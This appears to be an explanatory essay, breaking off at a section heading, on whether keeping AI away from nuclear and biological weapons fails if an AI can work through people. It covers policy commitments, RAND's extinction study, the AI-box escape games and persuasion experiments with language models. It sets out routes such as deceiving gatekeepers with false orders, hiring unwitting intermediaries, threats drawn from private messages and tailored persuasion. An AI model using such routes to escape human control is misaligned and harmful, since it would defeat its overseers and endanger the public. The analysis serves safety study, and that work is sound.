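# Denying AI direct access to weapons, and whether persuading people gets around it

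## The safeguard and the argument that persuasion defeats it

Denying AI systems direct access to nuclear and biological weapons is one of the simplest safeguards proposed against an AI catastrophe. Direct access means the technical ability to operate a weapon or release a biological agent with no human act in between. If a state keeps AI out of its missile launch systems, for example, a launch still needs a person, whatever the AI computes or recommends. Much of the safeguard's appeal is that a government can adopt it without first working out how to make AI systems trustworthy.

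In September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that rogue AI could destroy humanity, Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divided the danger into two broad paths, in which people either weaponise very powerful AI or lose control of it. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) had already named an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI among the risks of rapid progress. Denying AI direct access to weapons mainly addresses this second path, because a person who already wants a weapon and uses AI as a helper doesn't need to be persuaded.

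The main objection is that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would not need direct access to weapons, because it could persuade, deceive or pay someone who has it. If so, the safeguard may offer very little protection. But the objection combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

### What there is to deny

Nuclear weapons already exist, behind guards and procedures, so the question of access is who or what can complete the steps that lead to their use. A gatekeeper is any person whose consent or action those steps require. Denying an AI direct access means ensuring that at least one gatekeeper always remains.

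Governments have taken some steps towards this. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a provision of the annual US defence act, made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear decision. A Senate bill would also prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

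The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines under which such systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained, probably more because they dislike outside rules than because they want to let machines decide. The resolution cites the US–China affirmation and a similar French and British policy.

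The latest step came in November 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* pointed out that he described no written agreement, no definition of a major operation and no means of checking compliance.

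Most of these commitments guarantee that a human will be present at the moment of decision, and the persuasion objection is about that human. Sky News Arabia describes how the guarantee could become meaningless: an AI gathers the information, picks the target and proposes the timing, and an officer with neither time nor independent information approves. Some of the official texts cover more than the final decision. Section 1638 also covers the checking of messages from command authorities, and the French and British policy covers actions critical to "informing" a decision as well as executing it.

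So far, AI has had more of a role in handling military information than in firing weapons. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that bringing AI into nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon, although work continues on uses such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent military operations. Automation around nuclear weapons predates current AI. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms-control official on the US National Security Council, cites Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was built so that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an attack destroyed its leadership.

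Biological weapons are different because there is usually no finished weapon to guard, although some dangerous agents are kept in guarded laboratory collections. Someone has to obtain the agent or make it, so "access" means access to materials, skills and laboratories. These are spread across companies, universities and individuals, and no single authority can withhold them all. A government could deny AI systems direct access in the narrow sense by forbidding them to run laboratory equipment unattended, but people could still do the same work by hand at an AI's request.

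An intermediary is anyone who carries out a physical or official act on an AI's behalf, whether or not they guard anything. An unwitting intermediary does so without knowing the purpose of the act, or without knowing that an AI asked for it. In the nuclear case, the relevant people are few, trained and known to their employer. In the biological case, some are gatekeepers, such as the staff of a DNA supplier who decide whether to fill an order, and others are simply people who can do useful physical work.

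### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. The AI can communicate with people.
2. Some person can perform or permit the act that the AI cannot perform for itself.
3. The AI can get that person to do it.
4. The act is enough to bring about a catastrophe.
5. Nobody stops the catastrophe in time.

An AI with no direct access could therefore still cause the catastrophe. This conclusion needs all five premises, which is easiest to see by removing them one at a time.

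The argument assumes that the AI can communicate with people, since otherwise it could not persuade them. This is the least contested premise, because an AI that never communicated with anyone would be of little use, and the systems that worry people talk to the public every day. Still, a developer could restrict who talks to a particularly dangerous system and what they talk about.

The second premise assumes that a single person can do what the plan requires, which is not always true. Under a two-person rule, nobody can complete a dangerous act alone, so the AI has to persuade at least two people or fool one into believing that the other has agreed. Something similar can happen in biology without any rule, because one person may have the laboratory and another the skill.

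Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, that the AI can get people to act. But an AI that persuades people may still not get a working weapon. The fourth premise fails if a technician botches the work, a parcel proves useless, or an officer believes a false report but finds that the order does not validate. The fifth fails if a colleague becomes suspicious and alerts someone, or if a public-health response contains an outbreak.

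Sceptics often challenge these last two. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, for example, stresses the physical limits that even a superintelligent AI would have to overcome and the "natural checkpoints" at which people could step in. Someone with this view can accept that the AI has unlimited powers of persuasion and still reject the conclusion.

The chance that the whole argument holds is the product of the chances of its five premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If each of those chances were 80 percent, the whole argument would have a chance of about 33 percent, which is less than most people would guess from reading the list. The estimates have to assume the earlier premises because the premises are related. An AI that can deceive a trained officer can probably also deceive the people who would investigate, so if the third premise is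 true, the fifth is more likely to be. Multiplying five separate estimates therefore gives a figure that is too low. Repeated attempts complicate the calculation further, since an AI that fails once may be able to try again with somebody else.

Even if all five premises hold, the argument shows only that denying direct access is not sufficient. The safeguard can still help, because an AI that must work through people has to contact them, and each contact takes time and creates a possible witness.

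### One particular gatekeeper, or anyone at all

People who make the objection often confuse two versions of it. In the first, the AI must persuade a particular gatekeeper, such as an officer who holds a launch key. It cannot choose a more gullible officer, and this one has been trained for the situation, has colleagues nearby, and knows that an unexpected request to use the weapon is exactly what an attacker would send. In the second, the AI needs just one person among billions who is willing to help or can be fooled into helping.

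The two versions support different conclusions. Someone somewhere would almost certainly agree, but this is irrelevant to a missile silo because that person doesn't work there. In the scenario where an AI orders DNA or proteins by mail, officers may train to refuse improper orders, but that has no bearing on whether a stranger would accept a parcel and follow the instructions inside.

A little arithmetic shows why the any-person version sounds so strong. Suppose that the chance of any one person agreeing is *p*, and that the AI approaches *n* people independently. The chance that at least one agrees is

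1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If only one person in a million would agree and the AI approaches a million people, the chance that at least one says yes is about 63 percent. With three million people, it is about 95 percent. On this model, persuasive skill hardly matters, because an AI can make up for a poor pitch by approaching more people.

The model leaves out the people who raise the alarm. Suppose that each approach has a chance *q* of ending in a report, and that the first report ends the whole effort. However many people the AI may approach, the chance that a yes arrives before a report is then

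*p* / (*p* + *q*).

If each person still has a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing, but one in a thousand reports the approach and a single report ends the campaign, the AI succeeds in about one campaign in a thousand, even with an endless supply of people. In practice, one report of a strange message would rarely end a campaign, so this second model overstates the strength of the defence. But it shows that the any-person version depends on how often people agree relative to how often they report the approach, rather than on the size of the world's population.

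That ratio changes completely when the intermediaries don't know what they are helping with. If the AI asks someone to do something ordinary, such as forwarding a package, that person is likely to agree and has nothing to report. The any-person version is therefore much stronger when each request looks harmless than when someone must knowingly agree to mass murder.

The need for skill further reduces the number of people who could help. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand would go along with a dubious request, and one in a hundred thousand has the expertise the work demands. If the two traits are unrelated, about 80 people in a world of eight billion have both. The AI needs only one of them, but it would have to find that person without alerting the far larger number of experts who would refuse. If it instead chooses the easiest person to fool, it will usually end up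 with someone who cannot do the hardest part of the job. The any-person version of the argument therefore makes the third premise easier to satisfy but tends to make the second and fourth harder.

### Four ways of moving people

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the content is true or false. Deception is persuasion that works by creating a false belief. An AI might also offer money or make a threat, and then its words matter less than its ability to pay or to carry out the threat. How much persuasive skill an AI would need depends heavily on which of these methods it uses.

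Honest argument is the hardest method of persuasion, because the AI has to tell a person truthfully what the act is and what it will do, and still make them want it. When the result is a catastrophe, almost everyone has overwhelming reasons to refuse, so an AI that could persuade an arbitrary gatekeeper would have to be better at argument than anyone on record. The exception is a person who already wants the outcome, who needs help more than persuasion. The AI-box experiments are the best-known attempt to find out what talk can achieve with a person who has resolved to refuse. In these role-plays, one person plays a confined AI and tries by text alone to get another to release it.

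The skill that deception requires varies widely. Giving someone a false reason for running an errand takes little. Convincing a launch officer that a real order has arrived is harder, because the officer can check the claim through channels that the AI may not control. The AI would need control of those channels more than eloquence. A 2025 study of AI and human extinction by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, distinguishes "soft" from "hard" disinformation, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Soft disinformation consists of messages about adversaries and political systems that lead decision-makers to think a nuclear strike necessary, while hard disinformation consists of manipulated technical data or signals. A false radar track, for example, is hard disinformation. It contains no argument, and an AI that could produce one would be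 exploiting the officer's reasonable trust in instruments.

Payment is the most ordinary of the four. Firms often hire strangers over the internet, and the strangers seldom ask what a task is for. An AI would need money, which it might earn or steal, and a way to transfer it. It could buy a lot of routine help if it hid its purpose, but far less if the purpose were plain. Few people would knowingly help kill millions at any price, and a trained gatekeeper who received an offer would have an obvious duty to report it.

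Threats depend on leverage. An AI that has read someone's private messages may know a secret that person wants to protect, and it can state the threat in one blunt sentence. But threats make an enemy of the person who receives them, who may comply and later tell the police. That is a serious drawback when the target is a gatekeeper with a security officer nearby, though it may not matter when the target is isolated and needs to do only one thing.

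Exceptional persuasive skill is essential mainly for winning a gatekeeper's knowing consent. Most other routes rely on false information, money or leverage, all of which competent human criminals already use. Evidence that AI systems are poor orators would do little to rule out those routes. An AI's ability to hire someone for an errand is also weak evidence that it could talk an officer into a launch.

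### Present systems and superintelligence

The objection also means different things depending on the AI in question. It may mean that present systems can get some people to do some things. Researchers can test how far this is true with experiments and records of real incidents. It may also mean that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including persuasion, could get almost anyone to do almost anything. This claim rests on extrapolation because there is no superintelligence to test.

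The extrapolation has some basis. Swindlers and cult leaders have persuaded people to give up their savings and occasionally their lives, and it would be surprising if nothing could be more persuasive than a human. But those people selected themselves, usually over months or years, so their cases are weak evidence of how a stranger with strict instructions would respond. Persuasion also differs from games such as chess, in which a much stronger player can force a win. A gatekeeper can stop reading, ask a colleague, or refuse to be moved by an argument they cannot answer. Nobody knows whether some level of skill would overcome all of these defenses, which is the central question.

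Evidence about present systems is only loosely relevant here. A much better model might sway trained people even if today's models fail to, and success with crowdworkers in a study doesn't show that any future system could persuade an officer who has a checklist. This problem affects the any-person version of the argument less, because that version doesn't require superintelligence. A system somewhat better than today's could probably find intermediaries for ordinary tasks by patiently holding many conversations at once, but there is no guarantee that those tasks would add up to a weapon.

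### RAND's extinction study and the reply to it

The most detailed opposing analysis is the 2025 RAND study. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

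They concluded that an AI would need four things. It would have to:

- adopt the objective of causing extinction;
- gain control over the key physical systems that create the threat;
- persuade humans to help, and hide its actions for long enough;
- keep operating without humans to maintain it.

RAND judges that the attempt would fail if any one requirement on its list were missing. Persuading humans and controlling physical systems are separate requirements on that list, so an AI would need to do both. This matters because, in the usual form of the persuasion argument, winning over the right person is enough to get the weapon.

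The separation is less sharp than it looks, because human help is one way of meeting the physical requirement. In the passages on pathogens that The Sociable quotes, RAND says that an AI would need either "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics" to act physically. Capable robots would let an AI act without human intermediaries, so it would no longer need to persuade anyone. RAND warns in a separate paper that the convergence of robotics with the most advanced AI threatens to worsen national security risks. A policy of denying direct access would have to cover capable robots too.

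The study was deliberately limited to human extinction, and Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was not enough to count. The team judged that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Humans are too widely dispersed, there would be less ash than after the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Because the team assumed for the sake of argument that the AI had access to the weapons, the study did not examine whether gatekeepers such as launch officers would resist an AI, and it is not evidence that they would.

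According to The Sociable, RAND considered three nuclear routes: a government deliberately brings AI into the decision chain, an AI deceives people into using the weapons, or an AI gains unauthorised control. Denying direct access blocks the first, at least where it would let a machine launch by itself, and is meant to block the third. It leaves open the second, deception, which is the route at issue here.

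RAND was more worried about pathogens. Extinction is a demanding standard. By Vermeer's arithmetic, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team still judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, limited mainly by communities that isolate themselves. In the report's more guarded wording, as quoted by The Sociable, RAND could neither determine whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

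A catastrophe short of extinction would need only two of the four requirements, control of physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive, which are the two that the safeguard and the objection are about. An AI could set off a nuclear exchange and stop working the following week, so it would not need to survive without maintainers. It would not need extinction as its objective either, since a narrower goal or a malfunction might be enough.

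Critics of the study mainly object to its scope. They argue that the event to fear is loss of control, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction. They cite the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand people in a country of nine million. An AI that had gained control, they argue, could cause extinction later, by any means and at its own pace. They add that it might manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire whomever it needed, and that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods RAND examined.

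The first part of this reply is strong, because RAND's standard excludes most of what a government would want to prevent, including a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions. The last part, that a superintelligence would find some other way, is weaker. It is impossible to refute, and for the same reason it gives a government nothing specific to guard against. The example of 1940 also assumes a good deal. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and whose soldiers followed orders, while an AI without direct access to weapons would first have to recruit an equivalent force.

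## What the AI-box role-play experiments show

In the early 2000s, people who discussed advanced AI on internet mailing lists often proposed keeping it in a box, meaning sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. The programmers would release it only once they believed it was safe. A boxed AI has no direct access to weapons or anything else outside, so the safeguard depends entirely on the person at the other end of the channel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used to reply that an AI smarter than any human would persuade that person to let it out. People usually answered that no words could move someone who had firmly decided to refuse.

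In July 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) used *AI-Box Experiments* to offer a bet to anyone who doubted that an AI could persuade a person to release it. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours in a private chat channel, and he would pay $10 if he was still in the box at the end. He had already played twice by then.

### The rules

After those two games Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. These are its main rules:

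- The players communicate only by text, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed minimum time.
- The AI player may not use real-world bribes or threats. Within the story, the AI player may lie, promise or threaten freely.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
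- Neither player ever reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Some of the detailed rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper tests the AI, the AI player decides the results. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. But the gatekeeper can win by typing "no" for two hours, and decides any dispute about the rules.

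Yudkowsky never claimed that the experiment was a fair contest. He told the mailing list that both sides should have a chance of winning in role-playing, but that if the AI side had no chance in his experiment, that would have been a legitimate answer. He played the two 2002 games before he wrote the protocol, when the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, but he says he kept to the AI player's rules.

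### The record

Both gatekeepers in 2002 released Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the AI. Nathan Russell did so in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Before his session, McFadzean knew that Russell had given in but still thought nothing could persuade him to do the same.

Yudkowsky briefly describes three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into a release. They seemed curious rather than truly certain that they would hold out, but he was tempted by the money and played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first of these games and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His full record is three releases in five games. He never added the later games to the protocol page, which lists only the first two,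 both of which ended in release.

Other people's games are less fully documented. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. It reports that gatekeepers released Yudkowsky and Corwin on "many—but not all" occasions, but doesn't give a separate figure for Corwin.

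The best-known later player is a forum member called Tuxedage. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins in September 2013, but only one was an escape. In the other game, Tuxedage played the gatekeeper and kept the AI in. By the end of that year, Tuxedage's stated record was three wins and three losses, which is correct only if it excludes the win as gatekeeper.

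*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes the game from the Gatekeeper's side. Its author, Datawitch, a software engineer, had told their housemate Ra that it was impossible to lose to anyone short of a superintelligence. The two played from separate rooms, with no money at stake, and after about four hours Datawitch typed the words that let the AI out. Datawitch felt as though they had run "a social marathon" and could hardly believe they had given in.

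Many gatekeepers have held out. In one player's series of games, no gatekeeper gave way, even when the AI asked only to send out fragments of itself that could not run. Several readers of Datawitch's account replied that they had won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease", and two offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could get past them. Tuxedage, who has won as the AI, described such wins as exceptions among many games.

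### Why the games do not give a rate

A critic who looked at these results, in *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, put the AI's success rate at about half. For Yudkowsky's own games the figure is 60 percent, but five games can't establish a rate with any precision. If the true chance of a release is *p*, and the games are independent, the chance of three or more releases in five is

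10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If the true release rate were 15 percent, the chance of three or more releases in five games would be about 2.7 percent, so a much lower rate would make the record very surprising. With a true rate of 95 percent, the chance of three or fewer releases would be only about 2.3 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 15 to 95 percent. Adding Tuxedage's six games as the AI gives six releases in eleven games and an interval of roughly 23 to 83 percent. This is still very wide, and combining the games treats two different persuaders as equally good.

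Higher stakes plausibly made gatekeepers firmer, but the record of Yudkowsky's five games can't settle the question alone. He won both games played for small sums and only one of the three played for larger sums. The gatekeeper who released him in that one later said that they had deliberately gone in indifferent to the money, out of interest in his methods, and doubted that he could beat anyone with a real outside motive to win. But if stakes made no difference and the two refusals fell at random among the five games, both would land among the three played for larger sums 30 percent of the time.

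These calculations also assume that the players are a fair sample of some population, which they aren't. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. That selects for confident people, who might be harder to persuade, but also for people who take long arguments about superintelligence seriously, which might make them much easier to persuade. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, wanted to play partly out of curiosity about their own response to the arguments.

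Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem. A gatekeeper who refuses for two hours, as everyone expected, has little to write about, and one of Datawitch's readers admitted to winning such a game without reporting it. Suppose the AI wins one game in ten, and players report every AI win but only one in nine refusals. In a hundred games, there would be ten releases and ninety refusals. Only ten of the refusals would become public, so the AI would appear to win half the time. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but these are plausible. Selective reporting is less of a concern for Yudkowsky's own five games because he disclosed his losses.

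The games can refute the claim that nobody could ever talk a resolute person into releasing an AI, because one honest report of a release is a counterexample. Yudkowsky said in July 2002 that people kept saying nothing could convince them, and that he wanted to show they were wrong. If the reports are true, he succeeded on that narrow point. He also called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is about right.

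The experiments also cast doubt on how well people can judge their own resistance to persuasion. Russell, McFadzean and Datawitch were all wrongly confident beforehand that they could resist, while other gatekeepers were just as confident and did resist. Confidence therefore isn't a sign of weakness either, and an organisation that chose its gatekeepers by asking whether they could resist persuasion would learn very little from the answers.

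### Secrecy

Nobody outside Yudkowsky's games knows what he said. When a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky replied that readers would decide they wouldn't have been convinced. He said that if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He later added that he had used no clever trick or bribe and "just did it the hard way".

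Yudkowsky's prediction about readers has some support. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) described a game openly. In the highest-rated reply, a reader recalled Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy, then said they would never have done what this gatekeeper did if they were worried about an unfriendly AI. A persuader who knew that reader would presumably have tried something else. Being unmoved by an argument meant for another person is therefore poor evidence that no argument would work on you.

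Privacy may also be necessary for the game to work. Datawitch said things to Ra that they wouldn't want on a public forum, and thought the conversation would have gone differently if they hadn't expected it to stay private. A gatekeeper who expects the conversation to be published has an extra reason to refuse, because they probably don't want to be known as the person who fell for it.

Because the conversations are kept secret, outsiders can learn that a gatekeeper released the AI but not why. The gatekeeper may have met an argument that would shake almost anyone, or may have been tired, grown fond of the character, or thought that a reported release would make people take AI risk more seriously. A reader of Datawitch's account raised this last possibility, as well as that of a secret bribe. Each explanation has different consequences for a real safeguard. A reader who says "I wouldn't have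 been convinced by that" may be fooling themselves, or may have correctly noticed that the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that wouldn't apply elsewhere.

Experimenters could get some of the benefit of openness without publishing everything. The same reader suggested that a trusted third party could read the conversation and report only whether it involved a bribe or a wish to help the cause. This is feasible, since someone read the log of Tuxedage's winning game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Hal Finney (2002), a computer scientist on the original mailing list, wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been and what consequences they had imagined if they gave in. He proposed that outsiders question each gatekeeper in public before the game to show how firm the commitment was. Yudkowsky found this very interesting and said he would suggest it next time.

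### Whether humans are secure systems

Yudkowsky's standard reply to proposals for boxing an AI is that "humans are not secure systems", a comparison with computer security. A program is secure, roughly, if no input can make it do what its owner has forbidden. If such an input exists, finding it is enough for an attacker to succeed. On this view, a human gatekeeper also takes inputs, and an intelligent enough attacker will find the words that get the gatekeeper to release the AI.

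The slogan is true in a modest sense. Confidence tricksters and spies showed long before these games that people with authority sometimes use it for someone who shouldn't have it. But the argument that persuasion would defeat any gatekeeper rests on much stronger assumptions. Suitable words must exist for the particular person on duty, and the AI must be able to find them in the time available, from what it can learn about that person, before anyone interrupts.

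Yudkowsky defends the stronger claim mainly by arguing that when people can't think of anything that would convince them, their minds have only searched for such an argument and not yet found one. This is a good reply to "I can't imagine it, so it can't happen", but it doesn't show that such an argument exists. A person might have no weakness that an argument could exploit, or might have one that takes months of close acquaintance to discover.

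The players' experience suggests that weaknesses differ a great deal between people. Tuxedage doubts there is any easy, universal trigger and thinks the AI player has to look for one that works on the particular opponent. Another AI player built an entire game around an approach that they said would have worked on them. The gatekeeper answered "Acknowledged", and the player eventually gave up. Afterwards the gatekeeper guessed that the same approach would have worked on about 15 percent of the forum's readers.

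The guess is rough, but if it is right, an AI that approached ten such gatekeepers separately, with none warning the others, would have about an 80 percent chance of persuading at least one. A system that lets any one gatekeeper open the gate can therefore fail even if people are generally hard to persuade.

### From the box to a weapon

The game makes the gatekeeper's job harder in several ways than it would be in a weapons facility. The player is alone, has to keep reading and replying, and can't ask a colleague for an opinion. The critic who put the success rate at half found it very hard to believe that Yudkowsky, if he were in jail, could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours, let alone half the time. Part of the difference is that a guard works in an institution, where other people are watching and the guard has a job to lose.

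The gatekeeper in the game also has very little to lose. Everyone knows that the AI is a person at a keyboard and that typing the words will release nothing. A reader of Datawitch's account asked how giving in then could predict what anyone would do if they thought the danger was real. A large bet only partly solves this, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when the AI has made a convincing case within the story. The result then depends partly on how much the player wants to keep the money.

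The game also removes the protection of delay. When asked whether they still endorsed releasing Tuxedage, SoundLogic was unsure at first and later said no, although the effect of the persuasion had lasted quite a while. If persuasion wears off, a rule that makes a gatekeeper wait a day and then confirm could prevent some mistakes. But under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player can declare that the day is over. Tuxedage's revised rules put even more pressure on the gatekeeper by forbidding them to answer "k" to everything or do something else during the game.

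An honest gatekeeper can also come to believe that releasing an AI is the right thing to do, and it might be, since a well-meaning superintelligence could cure diseases or prevent a worse AI from appearing. It is much harder to find a good reason to release a deadly pathogen, or to launch a missile without a genuine order.

Yudkowsky was aware of many of these limits. His protocol lists variants for other people to try, including one in which a committee must agree before releasing the AI and one in which the gatekeeper can physically release it but isn't authorized to. In the variant closest to a weapons procedure, each member of a committee could release the AI alone but isn't authorized to do so without the others. The AI can talk secretly to any member, who may report the conversation. Yudkowsky said he didn't have time to run anything so complicated, but results from such games would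 be more useful here than another contest between two people.

In other ways, the game is too easy for the gatekeeper. One AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes to an anonymous gatekeeper who acted like a bureaucracy, declaring some proposals illegal and checking others with imaginary colleagues. The player estimated that this made everything take three times as long. But during the game, the gatekeeper gave the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and allowed the release into the atmosphere of tiny robots the AI had designed. A real AI might have needed nothing more. The rules still counted the game as a win for the gatekeeper because nobody had knowingly agreed to let the AI out.

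That rule makes sense in a test of whether words can change a firm decision, but it excludes false orders, which an AI could use to deceive a weapons gatekeeper. The game also bans real payments and real threats, so it doesn't test bribery or coercion. The gatekeeper in the game knows from the start that the other party is an AI that wants to get out, and few people who handled a dangerous shipment or message would have such a clear warning.

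The persuader in these games is also limited by being human and usually having only one evening. Datawitch argued that a superintelligence could work on a gatekeeper through eight-hour shifts, day after day, and could have read years of their private messages. Ra had some of this personal knowledge from having lived with Datawitch, and Tuxedage advises against playing friends partly because a friend can tailor the arguments better. Datawitch was already certain before the game that a real superintelligence could get out, so their conclusion isn't an independent finding, but human players do have less time and information than a superintelligence could have.

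A language model could now play the AI, which would remove the need to extrapolate from a human player. No published game from 2025 or 2026 seems to set a real model against human gatekeepers who have resolved to refuse. The closest work is controlled studies such as *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compare models with motivated or expert human persuaders but don't ask the people being persuaded to act as gatekeepers.

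## How persuasive AI systems are when measured

Controlled experiments avoid two weaknesses of the AI-box games, because the persuader is a real AI system and the researchers count failures as well as successes. The largest comparison with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers at Oxford University, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, committing to their main analyses before collecting any data.

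### AI against expert humans

The first three experiments were about opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then gave a new rating. The researchers didn't say whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead. After adjusting for people's starting views, the persuasive effect is

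average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement after the neutral chat.

An effect of 10 therefore means that people ended up ten points more favourable on average, not that 10 percent of them changed sides.

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, had an effect of about 13 points. They beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
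|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
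| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best humans in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the issues and earned a bonus for each conversation. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but improved by only about one point, which could be chance. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 individual humans had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

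### Where the advantage comes from

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and response time, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6 points.

The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to its making more factual claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy seemed to make little difference. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger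 share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker than the comparison with debaters, because nobody varied that number while holding everything else fixed. The restriction changed length, speed and content together. Even if the number of claims does matter, the reason is unclear. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

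If an AI's main advantage in persuasion is how much it can write, an organisation could reduce that advantage by limiting the amount and speed of its messages to a gatekeeper. That would still leave the AI as persuasive as a world-class debater.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, finds out what someone knows and wants before deciding what to tell them. In their game, the persuader tries to get a target to choose its favourite of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, four of which the target doesn't know. Learning two particular facts will make the target switch to the persuader's favourite, but a persuader who reveals everything loses, because the full set of facts favours a different proposal. The persuader can see what the target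 knows and values in one version of the game, but has to ask in the other.

The first target was a simple program that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had. When o3 could see the program's facts and values, it won 65 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for human persuaders. When it had to ask for that information, it won 6 percent, no better than chance, while humans won 29 percent. o3 tended to hand out facts without asking enough questions to know which ones would help.

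But o3 did much better against people. When human targets chose according to their own real preferences, it won 43 percent of games with their views hidden and 94 percent with their views visible, compared with 37 and 54 percent for human persuaders. The 94 percent comes from only 18 games, so it is rough. In a related version with assigned preferences, human targets, unlike the program, often volunteered what they wanted to know and were willing to accept a proposal that suited both sides.

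A gatekeeper who acts only on specified facts is more like the program than like the human targets. But the program answered every question truthfully, which a trained gatekeeper would not do.

### When the AI argues for a falsehood

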